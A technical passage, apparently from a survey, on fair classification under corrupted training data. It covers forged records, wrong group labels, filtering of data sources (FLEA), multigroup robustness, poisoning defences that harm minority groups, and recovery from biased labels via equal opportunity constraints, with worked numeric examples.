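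Calibration applies to scores between 0 and 1. If forged records lower the share of positive labels to 0.6 among minority applicants with score 0.7, the learner can give those applicants a score of 0.6 instead. Over the whole population, these changes total at most about α. The learner must be able to add new score values after seeing the file, but it never has to change the majority's scores. Blum and colleagues also define parity calibration, which also requires the two groups to have the same distribution of scores. Under this requirement, the loss becomes constant.

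Suppose the true positive rate, which equal opportunity compares, is 95 percent in both groups, and forged records push the measured rate of a very small group to almost 100 percent. The learner can raise the large group's rate or lower the small group's. Raising the large group's rate takes many random invitations, because inviting people at rate p reaches only a share p of the suitable people the classifier had missed. To get from 95 to 100 percent, the learner would have to invite everybody in the large group. Lowering the small group's rate takes random rejections at a rate of only about 5 percent. By Blum and colleagues' own formula for p, the learner can do this without identifying the forged records, although their paper likens it to finding a needle in a haystack because the learner can't identify them.

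The adversary therefore does more damage by pushing a small group's rate down from 100 percent. In the proof of the lower bound, the small group's share is √α, which is 10 percent when α is 1 percent. Half of each group is suitable, and one rule in the class classifies everyone correctly. In a file of 10,000 records, the adversary forges 100 minority applications identical to those of unsuitable applicants and labels them suitable. The correct rule rejects them, so its measured true positive rate in the minority falls to 495 in 595, or 83 percent. The learner can equalise the rates by inviting every unsuitable minority applicant, which misclassifies about 5 percent of the population, or by rejecting 17 percent of the suitable majority applicants, which misclassifies about 7.6 percent. So corrupting 1 percent of the records lowers accuracy by at least 5 points.

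The square root comes from the choice between these two repairs. Repairing the small group causes a loss of at most about r, the group's share, and repairing the large group causes a loss of roughly α/r. The adversary gains most when the two losses are similar, which happens when r is about √α. If r stays fixed, the loss is proportional to α once α is small enough.

Under equalized odds, the adversary can use a tiny minority to make decisions about the majority no better than guessing. Suppose the minority makes up 1 percent of the 10,000 applications, α is 1 percent and half of each group is suitable. The adversary uses its 100 records to copy every minority application with the opposite label, so each one appears once as suitable and once as unsuitable. Every classifier, randomised or not, then invites minority applicants at the same rate whichever label they have. Equalized odds requires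 the majority's rates to match the minority's for each label, so the classifier must also invite suitable and unsuitable majority applicants at the same rate. It therefore misclassifies half of the majority.

Allowing small differences between the groups helps little. Even if each rate may differ by 10 points, the majority's error rate is still at least 40 percent. A larger minority offers more protection. If the minority makes up 10 percent of the population, 100 copies cover only a tenth of the minority, and the forced error among the majority falls to about 9 percent.

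The adversary can use the same copies against predictive parity. Whatever the classifier does, half of the minority applicants it invites are labelled "suitable" in the file, so parity requires that half of the majority applicants it invites are too. Since half of the whole majority is suitable, the error rate there is again 50 percent. The classifier can't avoid this by rejecting the whole minority, because the definition requires some positive decisions in each group.

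### Fair on the file and fair in the population

Blum and colleagues' definition of a robust learner requires the classifier to have equal rates on the corrupted data and an error rate on the clean distribution close to that of the best fair classifier. It doesn't limit the gap in rates between groups on the clean distribution. In the example with three rules, the repaired classifier invites 40 percent of each group on the file, but only 37.3 percent of real minority applicants. The correct rule had no gap, and the repair created one of 2.7 points. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that enforcing fairness on biased training data doesn't guarantee it on unbiased test data.

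Still, a bound on the true gap follows from Proposition 3, which limits the shift in each group's rate. If the groups' shares are r_A and r_B, and D̂ is the gap on the corrupted data, then with enough data

D_par(h) ≤ D̂(h) + α/((1 − α)r_A + α) + α/((1 − α)r_B + α).

For a classifier with no measured gap and α = 0.01, this gives:

| Smaller group's share | Shift in the smaller group | Shift in the larger group | True gap at most |
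|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.168 | 0.011 | 0.18 |

The sum is slightly too pessimistic because it counts the same forged records against both groups. With these shares, the shift in the smaller group alone limits the true gap. The inequality also holds for deterministic classifiers, and it doesn't require the class to contain a fair classifier. An auditor who knows α and assumes the corrupted records were chosen at random could apply it to any classifier.

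Combined with the accuracy theorem, it yields this certificate:

*For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, every clean distribution on which some classifier in the class has no demographic parity gap, and every malicious adversary of rate α < 1/2, the classifier in the expanded class that makes the fewest errors on the corrupted data among those with no gap there has, given unlimited data, an error rate on the clean distribution at most 3α/(1 − α) above that of the most accurate gap-free classifier in the original class, and a demographic parity gap on the clean distribution of at most α/((1 − α)r_A + α) + α/((1 − α)r_B + α).*

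For equal opportunity, r_A is replaced by the share of people who are in group A and have a positive label, and r_B by the same share for group B. In the original hiring example, these shares are 4 and 45 percent. At 1 percent corruption, a classifier with no measured gap could have a true gap of about 20 percentage points.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

In Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 1, the excess error is the smaller of α/(1 − α) and 2P0P1, so it never exceeds α/(1 − α). Their Theorem 2, on equal opportunity, has the same upper limit. Only the excess unfairness can reach 100 points. These theorems therefore don't support the description by Blum and colleagues, who contrast their own result with what they call a constant loss of accuracy for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Konstantinov and Lampert do write that the adversary can keep a learner "a constant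 away from optimality", but this distance is constant only in that more data doesn't reduce it.

The two papers measure different kinds of damage. Konstantinov and Lampert let the learner return a classifier with any gap and judge it on both error and gap, so corruption can make the classifier less fair. Blum and colleagues require the measured gap to be zero, which means the damage has to appear as lost accuracy. Under that requirement, a learner without randomised classifiers can lose a constant amount of accuracy, like the 40 points in the example with three rules. In *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift*, Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the accuracy of the best fair classifier of any kind is no longer robust to malicious corruption if the classifier has to be deterministic.

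The new theorem also doesn't apply to most of the populations that the earlier theorem relies on. It assumes that some classifier in the original class has no gap on the clean distribution, but even the fairer classifier in the earlier four-profile example, h_U, has a gap of 97 points. Enforcing parity in that example by combining h_U with coin flips would misclassify nearly a fifth of all applicants, even on clean data.

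### Knowing the group and deciding by lot

The assumption that the class contains a fair classifier is easy to meet, since a rule that rejects everybody has no gap between groups. But the theorem only guarantees accuracy close to that of the best fair classifier in the class, which may be inaccurate. Blum and colleagues also assume unlimited data and don't work out how many records a learner needs. For equal opportunity, they require enough positive labels in each group, for example at least 5 percent, because a true positive rate based on very few people is too easy to shift.

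The classifier must also have access to each person's group when it decides, which is a harder condition to meet in practice. If privacy rules prevent this, the learner can't randomise decisions for one group alone. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example in which a decision-maker receives a report of each person's label that is always right for one group but sometimes wrong for the other. Without knowing the group, the decision-maker can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring the report. If the same amount of error were spread evenly over both groups, some useful rules would still be allowed. A decision-maker who knew the group could also use the report, by adding random errors to decisions about the group with accurate reports until the two groups' error rates matched.

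Random decisions are also hard to justify to the people they affect. In the example with three rules, only minority applicants are decided on at random, and this happens because somebody forged records in their group's name. Two of them could submit identical applications and get different answers, and the firm could not point to anything in the rejected application to explain the difference.

Later work suggests that far less randomisation may be enough. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the most accurate randomised fair classifier is robust to malicious corruption under demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality (equal rates of positive decisions among people with a negative label). This classifier randomises on at most one combination of features, though many applicants could share that combination. Their result concerns the best classifier of any kind, whereas Blum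 and colleagues' theorem holds for every hypothesis class with a fair member. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), the best fair classifier needs careful randomisation only when people fall exactly on the boundary between acceptance and rejection with positive probability.

Blanc offers another option for classifiers chosen for accuracy alone. If no single combination of features is common, a learner can draw a random decision once for each combination and keep it, with little change in the error rate. Identical applications then always get the same answer, although that answer was still chosen at random.

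The hiring file lies outside the malicious model, but it is covered by Blanc's guarantee against adversaries who choose which labels to change. If the class contains the correct rule, a randomised classifier with enough data can achieve an error rate of about α. That means 120 expected mistakes in 10,000, compared with 240 for deterministic classifiers.

In a closely related model, Blanc showed that this guarantee is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from fairness research. When the class includes rules that pick out groups, multiaccuracy requires the average prediction in each group to match the average label in the file. But the file labels 28 percent of minority applicants as suitable instead of 40 percent. And 120 mistakes are enough to reject every suitable applicant from the distrusted college.

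## Guarantees when only group records or some data sources are wrong

The bounds for the malicious adversary are loose partly because it can rewrite every part of a record. Better guarantees should be possible if it can change only one field or only some of the data sources. Limiting the adversary to the group field helps less than one might expect, because a gap between groups depends directly on who belongs to them. The guarantees improve far more when it can corrupt only a minority of the data sources, since the unavoidable error then disappears with enough data.

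### Wrong group records

In the main model of Celis and colleagues, the adversary chooses a fraction α of the records and changes only the group listed in each. This covers errors made by software that guesses missing groups. Those errors are often correlated across records, so they don't fit a model of independent random errors.

Their measure of fairness is the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest, so a ratio of 1 means no gap. The comparison classifier f\* is the most accurate of those in the class that have a ratio of at least τ on the clean distribution. The user sets the threshold τ, for example to 0.8.

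A few false group records can make a very unfair classifier look fair. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and a classifier invites 100 majority applicants and nobody else. If the adversary records 20 of those 100 as minority applicants, the classifier appears to invite about 1 percent of each group. The recorded ratio of the minority's invitation rate to the majority's is 0.99, but the true ratio is 0. A classifier that invites half of each group is much harder to misrepresent, because even 100 false group records lower its ratio only from 1 to 0.94.

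The learner therefore considers only classifiers that invite enough people from every group. It needs to know a floor λ, such that the people whom f\* invites from each group make up at least a share λ of the whole population. If f\* invites half of a 20 percent minority and at least as many people from the majority, λ is 0.1. The learner returns the classifier with the fewest errors on the file among those that meet two conditions, each with a small allowance for sampling error:

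- In every group, the people it invites make up at least λ − α of the file.
- Its ratio on the file is at least τ((1 − α/λ)/(1 + α/λ))².

The first condition is the stability constraint, which excludes the classifier that invites only 100 people. The second is weaker than requiring a ratio of τ, because the adversary may have made f\* look less fair than it is, and a stricter condition could exclude f\*.

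The proof uses the fact that changing a fraction α of the records can change any share of the file by at most α. A classifier that meets the first condition truly invites at least λ − 2α of the population from each group, so a shift of α can change its ratio only by a limited factor. Since f\* meets both conditions, the returned classifier makes no more errors on the file than f\* does. Each classifier's measured error can be off by α, so the returned classifier's true error rate is at most 2α higher than that of f\*. If no classifier in the class uses the recorded group as an input, false group records don't affect measured errors, and the same argument shows that the returned classifier's true error rate is no higher than that of f\*.

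The certificate for demographic parity is:

*For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension there is a learner, which knows α and λ, such that for every clean distribution on which f\* gives positive decisions to at least a share λ of the population from each group, every adversary that changes only the group attribute in a fraction α < λ/2 of the records and every δ between 0 and 1, the classifier it returns has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate at most 2α above that of f\* and a ratio of at least τ − 8ατ/(λ − 2α) on the clean distribution, apart from a sampling error that vanishes as the file grows.*

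The table gives the guaranteed ratio for λ = 0.1, τ = 0.8 and unlimited data. The last column uses the longer formula from the proof instead of the theorem's simplified version.

| False group records (α) | Ratio guaranteed by the theorem | Ratio guaranteed by the longer formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 0.5% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.32 |
| 2% | Vacuous | 0.09 |

The theorem's bound on the ratio guarantees nothing once α reaches λ/10. Celis and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve much on the theorem's growth rates. A learner whose loss of fairness stays below roughly α(1 − 4λ)/(10λ) must have an excess error of nearly a quarter, and no learner can guarantee an excess error below α. For small α and λ = 0.1, however, the theorem allows a loss of fairness about 130 times α(1 − 4λ)/(10λ).

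### Why the learner needs a floor

Without a floor, no learner can guarantee much, however small α is. The proof uses three populations that an adversary can make look the same. Suppose there are three kinds of applicant, A, B and C, and only those of kind A are suitable. Of 10,000 applicants, all but 24 belong to a large group made up almost entirely of A and B in nearly equal numbers. The other 24 form a small group, whose members differ between the populations:

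| Population | Members of the small group |
|---|---|
| First | 12 of kind A, 12 of kind B |
| Second | 12 of kind A, 12 of kind C |
| Third | 12 of kind B, 12 of kind C |

An adversary can make the second and third populations produce the same file as the first by changing about 24 group records, well under 1 percent. An accurate learner must invite A and reject B in the large group, so it invites about half of that group. In the small group, any rule makes the same decision about at least two of the three kinds. In the population where the small group consists of those two kinds, the rule invites either everyone in it or no one, and the ratio is about 0.5 or 0. Yet in each population, some almost perfectly accurate classifier invites half of the small group.

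At a threshold of 0.8, no learner can guarantee both an excess error below 0.5 and a ratio above 0.5. This holds for every class that can treat the six combinations of kind and group in all possible ways, including common classes such as decision trees.

### From group records to whole records

The proof of the guarantee depends only on the number of changed records, so the same bounds hold against the nasty adversary and apply to the hiring file. But at that file's corruption rate of 1.2 percent, the bound on the ratio is vacuous unless λ exceeds 12 percent. For equal opportunity, λ can be at most 4 percent, the share of applicants who are suitable and belong to the minority. The certificate therefore guarantees nothing about how the firm's classifier treats suitable minority applicants.

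### Random errors and chosen errors

Many earlier methods assume that group records are wrong at random. Suppose a classifier invites 600 of 2,000 minority applicants and 4,000 of 8,000 majority applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points in invitation rates. If each group record is wrong with probability 2.5 percent, about 250 records change, and the measured gap falls to about 18 points. Each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates, in proportions that can be calculated if the error rate is given. This yields two equations in two unknowns, so with enough data a learner can recover the true gap.

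An adversary who can change 250 group records could instead mark 250 invited majority applicants as minority applicants, which would cut the measured gap to 10.6 points. The correction for random errors would then give a gap of 11.7 points, and the learner would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Celis and colleagues tested this difference on 1,000 synthetic records with two groups of equal size. The task was easy on clean data because the most accurate classifier was almost always right and its ratio exactly met the threshold of 0.8. Their adversary computed the best fair classifier, then took people from one group whom that classifier had rightly rejected and recorded them in the other group, starting with those furthest from the decision boundary. The table compares their learner with an earlier method for random group errors.

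| False group records | Random-error method: accuracy | Random-error method: ratio | Worst-case method: accuracy | Worst-case method: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The method for random errors stayed fair but lost 20 points of accuracy correcting for errors that did not follow its model.

The results on COMPAS were less one-sided. The groups were men and women, a positive decision was a prediction that the person would not reoffend, and the adversary changed 3.5 percent of the group records. Under the same attack, the worst-case method reached a ratio of 0.92 at an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 for a classifier without a fairness constraint. A method that adjusts a trained classifier's decisions fell between them, with a ratio of 0.87 and an accuracy of 0.65, and the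 other methods had ratios of at most 0.84. In a second attack, the adversary changed the recorded group of people whom the best fair classifier had wrongly rejected. The worst-case method (ratio 0.91, accuracy 0.61) then did better than the adjustment method (0.83 and 0.58) on both measures, but a method for random errors reached a higher ratio of 0.97 at an accuracy of 0.57.

On Adult, the worst-case method again made the classifier fairer with a small loss of accuracy, and no competing method dominated it. When Celis and colleagues made the group errors random, the worst-case method did about as well as methods designed for random errors. Its main disadvantage in that setting is a weaker guarantee, which allows a loss of fairness even with unlimited data, whereas a learner that knows the rates of random errors can remove their effect.

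The certificate also doesn't guarantee the good results on COMPAS, because at 3.5 percent the bound is vacuous unless λ exceeds 0.35. For that, women would have to make up more than 35 percent of the defendants, and they make up about a fifth.

Another way to limit group errors is to bound how much they distort each group. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*, use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They study classifiers that rank people by score and measure their quality by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They compute the AUC separately for each pairing of groups, such as positive cases from the minority against negative cases from the majority. For each pairing,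 let γ be a bound on the distance between the true and recorded distributions. If no pairing's AUC exceeds the overall AUC under the recorded groups, then none exceeds it by more than that pairing's γ under the true groups.

This holds for any pattern of errors, random or chosen, but it limits only how far a pairing can be above the overall AUC. The overall AUC is a weighted average, so a pairing with a small weight can be much further below it. If the minority supplies 20 percent of both the positive and the negative cases, comparisons within the minority get 4 percent of the weight. With γ = 0.01, their AUC could be 0.24 below the overall figure. A stricter version of the method avoids this by requiring fairness for every distribution within distance γ of the recorded one. Its guarantee depends on γ being large enough, and Wu and colleagues estimate γ with pretrained AI models, which can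 also be wrong about people's groups.

### When most sources are clean

Organisations often collect data from several places, such as the hospitals in a chain. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) uses this structure to avoid the limits that apply to a single file. It assumes more than half of the N sources are clean. The adversary sees all the data and can completely rewrite the other sources, and the learner doesn't know which sources are clean.

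Their method, FLEA, compares every pair of sources in three ways:

- The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two sources in the measured error rate of any one classifier in the class.
- The disparity is the largest such difference in the measured demographic parity gap, counting which group the gap favours.
- The disbalance is the difference in a group's share of the records.

Checking every classifier would take too long, so FLEA estimates the first two measures by training classifiers. For the disparity, it trains a classifier to give positive decisions to one group in the first source and to the other group in the second. The better the trained classifier does this, the more a single classifier's measured fairness can differ between the two sources.

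FLEA adds the three numbers into a distance and discards sources that are far from most others. Suppose sources 1, 2 and 3 are clean and about 0.05 apart, and an adversary has filled sources 4 and 5 with identical false data at a distance of 0.6 from the clean ones. With five sources, FLEA scores each source by the third smallest of its distances, counting its distance of zero to itself. Each clean source scores 0.05 because it has two clean neighbours. Sources 4 and 5 each have only one close neighbour, so they score 0.6. FLEA keeps the three sources with the lowest scores, merges them and passes them to any fair learning method. FLEA keeps a corrupted source only if it is close to clean ones, and such a source can't do much harm because every classifier has nearly the same error and gap on it as on the clean sources.

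Disbalance matters because merging sources can create a gap in invitation rates between groups that no single source has. Suppose one source has 10 percent minority applicants, and a classifier invites 80 percent of each group. A second source of the same size has 90 percent minority applicants, and the classifier invites 20 percent of each group. In the merged data, it invites 26 percent of the minority and 74 percent of the majority.

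When the clean sources all come from the clean distribution, the certificate is:

*For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, every clean distribution, every adversary that rewrites fewer than half of N equally large sources and every δ between 0 and 1, once the number n of records per source is large enough, the error rate and the demographic parity gap of every classifier in the class on the data that FLEA keeps differ from those on the clean distribution by at most a term of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ.*

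No term in α remains, because the adversary can no longer make two populations look the same. Most sources are untouched samples of the true population, and the adversary can make only the minority look like samples of another population. If it controlled half of the sources, the learner could not tell which half was untouched.

Merging the data first removes this advantage. If two of five equally large sources are corrupt, 40 percent of the merged records are corrupt, and Kearns and Li's limit then rules out any guarantee better than guessing. So a firm that wants this protection has to track which source each application came from.

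### How well the filter works

Iofinova and colleagues divided each of four datasets into five sources, corrupted two of the five sources and trained classifiers with a penalty for unfairness. They tried eleven settings, including flipped labels, flipped groups, deliberately misleading records and no corruption. The table gives the largest demographic parity gap in any setting, in percentage points.

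| Dataset | All sources merged | After FLEA | Clean sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 22.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 21.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Drug use | 27.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| German credit | 21.3 | 6.6 | 5.6 |

FLEA's lowest accuracy was also within 1.4 points of the accuracy from the clean sources alone. An older filter that uses only error rates had almost no effect, because it removes a source only when its theory guarantees that the source is corrupted, which takes far more data. FLEA ranks sources instead of applying a threshold from the theory, which makes it useful on small datasets. However, its theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be in practice, so the gaps in the table are experimental results for particular attacks, not certified limits.

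Real sources also differ without any corruption. In a second experiment, each of 51 sources held census records from a different part of the United States. When 20 were corrupt, the gap was 26.6 points without the filter and 0.6 points with it. When 25 were corrupt, the gap with the filter was 5.8 points, compared with 0.4 for the clean sources alone.

For such cases the theorem adds an error proportional to the largest total variation distance between a clean source and the target population. The theorem requires this distance to be less than an eighteenth of the smaller group's share, or 2.8 percent for two equal groups. American states very probably differ by more than that, so the experiment succeeded under conditions that the theorem doesn't cover.

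### Errors that the filter cannot see

FLEA detects corruption only through disagreement between sources. If recruiters in all of a firm's offices distrust the same college, the offices' files agree with one another, and FLEA has no basis for discarding any of them. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because no source is a sample of the clean distribution.

The filter might miss even a bias in two of five offices. Suppose each office has 2,000 applications and the biased ones mislabel 1.2 percent of them, as in the hiring file. This changes any classifier's error rate by at most 1.2 points. Chance alone typically makes one classifier's error rate differ by about 1 point between two clean files of this size, and the largest difference across a whole class of classifiers is greater. The demographic parity gap doesn't change, because it ignores labels. The equal opportunity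 gap can change by 30 points, but the filter doesn't measure it and the theorem doesn't cover it. Iofinova and colleagues expect that similar filters could handle equal opportunity, though the analysis would be harder.

FLEA also needs all the records in one place. In federated learning, participants keep their records and send a server only updates to a shared model. *Fairis* proposes a defence in which each participant reports the equal opportunity gap of its own model, and the server gives less weight to participants with larger gaps. The server subtracts each reported gap from a constant slightly above 1 and sets the weights in proportion to the results. With a constant of 1.01 and gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the third participant gets 11 percent of the weight instead of a third. It would get 38 percent if it falsely reported a gap of zero, but the proofs assume that no participant misreports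 its gap.

Those proofs limit the attacker's influence, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the final model's unfairness. In an experiment on Taiwanese credit data, the method cut the attacker's weight from 21 percent under averaging by dataset size to 4.8 percent, but the honest participants' gap stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every rule tested. If the honest participants are as unfair as the attacker, the method gives all participants the same weight.

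### Keeping damage inside one group

When errors affect only some groups, a learner can at least prevent them from harming the others. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) shows that ordinary learners don't do this. Suppose a learner must predict the same label, 1 or 0, for everybody, and 5,010 of 10,000 labels are 1. Changing 11 labels in one group from 1 to 0 reverses the prediction for the whole population.

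Hu and colleagues call a learner multigroup robust if the average prediction for each group in a chosen collection, which may include overlapping groups, changes by no more than the data inside that group changes. Their method achieves this through multiaccuracy. It starts from any trained predictor and looks for a group where the sum of the predictions and the sum of the labels, each divided by the number of records in the whole file, differ by more than a tolerance ε. It then shifts every prediction in that group by ε to narrow the gap, and repeats the search. Each shift reduces the mean squared error on the file by at least ε², so the process ends after at most 1/ε² shifts.

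*For every finite collection of groups, every distribution of features, every adversary that changes labels and adds or deletes records without changing the size of the file, and every δ between 0 and 1, if the file is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total prediction for each group, as a share of the population, differs from what the same learner would have predicted from the clean file by at most the net change in the group's positive labels plus the number of its records added or removed, both divided by the size of the file, plus 4ε.*

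In the hiring file, this protects the majority, but not the minority, from errors in the minority's labels. With 120 wrong labels, the minority's average prediction can fall by 12 points, even before the allowance of 4ε. The certificate also concerns averages, so it doesn't determine who within a group gets a high prediction.

The allowance is large for small groups because ε is a share of the whole population. With ε = 0.01, the average prediction for a group making up a tenth of the population could still move by 40 points. The theorem also requires more than 260 million records for 100 groups at this tolerance.

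The experiments used far less data. Hu and colleagues predicted incomes from census records and changed labels only among White men. Ordinary classifiers' predictions became increasingly biased for White women, Black women and Black men, whose records were intact. After the correction, average predictions for these groups stayed close to their labels, and accuracy was similar. The correction also withstood an attack that targeted White women only by adding mislabelled records of similar White men.

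### Defences that delete minority records

Many practical defences delete individual records that seem unusual. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that this can also delete genuine minority records. They tested EPIc, which removes training examples that affect the model differently from other examples. On two image datasets, it removed genuine examples from the smallest group at a similar rate to forged examples.

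On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the smallest group. EPIc stopped the attack almost completely, but accuracy in the worst-served group was 40.5 percent, compared with 54.8 percent when the researchers prevented EPIc from deleting examples from small groups. Overall accuracy was 94 percent in both cases, so it did not reveal this loss. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the loss was between 3 and 7 points.

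Some methods for helping small groups can also strengthen an attack, because they give more weight to examples that a model finds hard to learn. On CelebA, one such method selected 96.7 percent of the smallest group for extra weight, along with 99.9 percent of the forged examples. The attack then succeeded 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent when the researchers kept the forged examples from gaining weight. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, forged examples are very likely to be harder to learn than genuine minority ones. Any cut-off that selects the minority examples as hard will then select the forged ones too. The theorem doesn't show that deletion must fail, since a defence could in principle delete only the hardest examples.

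FLEA could make a similar mistake with whole sources. An honest office whose applicants come mostly from a minority would differ from the others in disbalance, and the filter might discard it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that clean sources are alike.

A small set of verified records could help distinguish unusual people from false data, but only if it includes enough unusual people. Existing defences of this kind use between 10 and 1,000 trusted examples, usually drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that such sets contain too few minority examples to protect the minority. In the hiring example, 100 randomly chosen applications would include about four from suitable minority applicants and one from a suitable applicant from the distrusted college. The firm would need about 80 applications from suitable minority applicants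 to estimate, within 10 percentage points, what share of them the classifier invites. To get that many, it would have to verify roughly 2,000 applications chosen at random, or 200 if it verified only minority applications, which would require its group records to be correct.

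## Biased labels that follow a known pattern

If label errors occur in only one direction and only in one group, a learner can sometimes undo their effect completely. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied data in which some positive records of a disadvantaged group are missing or carry a negative label. They proved that a learner can find the classifier that is most accurate on the clean distribution by requiring equal opportunity on the biased data. The learner doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong, but the groups and the errors must meet several strict assumptions.

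### Errors in one direction and one group

The model starts from the most accurate classifier, h\*, which may apply a different rule to each group. Blum and Stangl make two assumptions about the clean distribution:

- h\* gives positive decisions to the same share p of each group.
- Each person's true label differs from the decision of h\* with the same probability η < 1/2, independently of everything else.

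Here η is the error rate of h\*, not a corruption rate. Even h\* makes errors because features don't fully determine who is suitable. Together, the assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates (shares of positive labels).

The bias affects only the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population. Each of its positive records stays in the file with probability β_pos, and each negative record with probability β_neg. For example, suitable people might be missing because they had better options elsewhere. Each remaining positive label then turns negative with probability ν, as might happen when the labels are a prejudiced manager's old ratings.

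Suppose a firm has 20,000 applications, 25 percent of them from a minority, and half of each group is suitable. The best rule misclassifies 10 percent of applicants (η = 0.1). No records are missing, but the recruiters marked half of the suitable minority applicants, picked at random, as unsuitable (ν = 0.5). As a result, 1,250 labels, or 6.25 percent, are wrong.

| | Applicants | Truly suitable | Labelled suitable |
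|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, invited by h\* | 7,500 | 6,750 | 6,750 |
| Majority, rejected by h\* | 7,500 | 750 | 750 |
| Minority, invited by h\* | 2,500 | 2,250 | 1,125 |
| Minority, rejected by h\* | 2,500 | 250 | 125 |

Of the 2,500 minority applicants whom h\* invites, 1,375 now have a negative label. A learner that only counts errors on the file makes fewer of them by rejecting all 2,500 than by inviting them. It also rejects the other minority applicants, so it rejects the whole group.

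This effect sets in abruptly. Plain training still finds h\* as long as the recruiters mislabel fewer than 44 percent of the suitable minority applicants. If the records of suitable applicants went missing instead, plain training would find h\* until 89 percent were lost. Mislabelling does more damage because each error removes a positive label and adds a negative one.

### Why requiring equal opportunity works

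A classifier's measured true positive rate depends only on records with a positive label. In this model, a random sample of the minority's suitable members has positive labels, so with enough data the measured rate equals the true rate. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) point out in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that this holds for every classifier. The same classifiers therefore satisfy equal opportunity in the recorded data and in the population, and the learner only has to find the best of them.

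| Classifier | Errors on the file | True errors | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h\* | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| h\* for the majority, reject the minority | 2,750 | 4,000 | 90 points |
| Reject everybody | 8,750 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Invite everybody | 11,250 | 10,000 | 0 |

Rejecting every minority applicant reduces the errors on the file by 250. But under the constraint, a learner that rejects all suitable minority applicants must also reject all suitable majority applicants. This adds 6,000 errors because the majority's labels are correct.

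The proof has to rule out every other classifier that satisfies the constraint. Suppose such a classifier rejects some people in a group whom h\* invites, and invites some whom h\* rejects. It could stop inviting nine of the people h\* rejects and instead invite one whom h\* invites. Its true positive rate would stay the same, because the nine include 0.9 suitable people on average and the one is suitable with probability 0.9. Its expected errors on the file would fall by 8, in whichever group the exchange is made. Repeating the exchange leaves a classifier that differs from h\* in only one direction in each group.

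Equal opportunity then requires the difference to have the same direction and size in both groups. Each further step away from h\* changes the number of errors by the same amount, so the minimum must lie at one end of the range. The only candidates are h\*, rejecting everybody and inviting everybody. Theorem 4.1 has two conditions, which ensure that h\* makes fewer errors on the biased data than the other two:

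(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β_pos − ηβ_neg] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − η(1 − 2ν)β_pos] > 0

The first condition compares h\* with rejecting everybody, and the second compares it with inviting everybody. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.575 and 0.825, so both conditions hold. The certificate is:

*For every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension that contains the best rule for each group, every clean distribution on which these rules give positive decisions to the same share of each group and every true label differs from the rule's decision independently with the same probability η < 1/2, and every bias of the kind described with β_pos and β_neg above 0 and ν < 1 that meets the two conditions, the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data among those with no equal opportunity gap there is, given unlimited data, exactly h\*.*

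If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold for every such bias. In the example, the learner would still recover h\* even if the recruiters mislabeled 99 percent of the suitable minority applicants.

### Where other corrections fail

Equalized odds also compares people with a negative label. In the example, h\* invites 10 percent of the majority applicants labelled unsuitable, but 37 percent of the minority applicants with that label, many of whom are in fact suitable. A learner that enforces equalized odds on the file therefore has to discard h\*. If positive records are missing rather than mislabelled, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity, because all the negative labels are correct.

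Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Suppose h\* is always right and invites half of each group, but half of the minority's positive records are missing. Of every 100 minority applicants, 75 remain in the file, and h\* invites 25 of them. Its invitation rate in the file is one third for the minority and one half for the majority, so a parity constraint excludes h\*.

Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar problems when labels are wrong. But flipping labels alone doesn't change the features, so h\* keeps equal invitation rates. Sharma and Deshpande give exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers h\*, and the example with ν = 0.5 meets them. They also state these conditions for missing records, but their formulas use invitation rates on the original features, before any records go missing. Their result therefore doesn't show that enforcing parity on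 the file recovers h\* in the case above.

Reweighting needs no fairness constraint. The learner counts each positive label in the minority several times, so that the weighted ratio of positive to negative labels matches the majority's. In the example, the minority has 1,250 positive and 3,750 negative labels, so each positive label counts three times. Among the minority applicants whom h\* invites, positive labels now outweigh negative ones by 3,375 to 1,375, and the learner invites them again. Among those whom h\* rejects, negative labels still outweigh positive ones.

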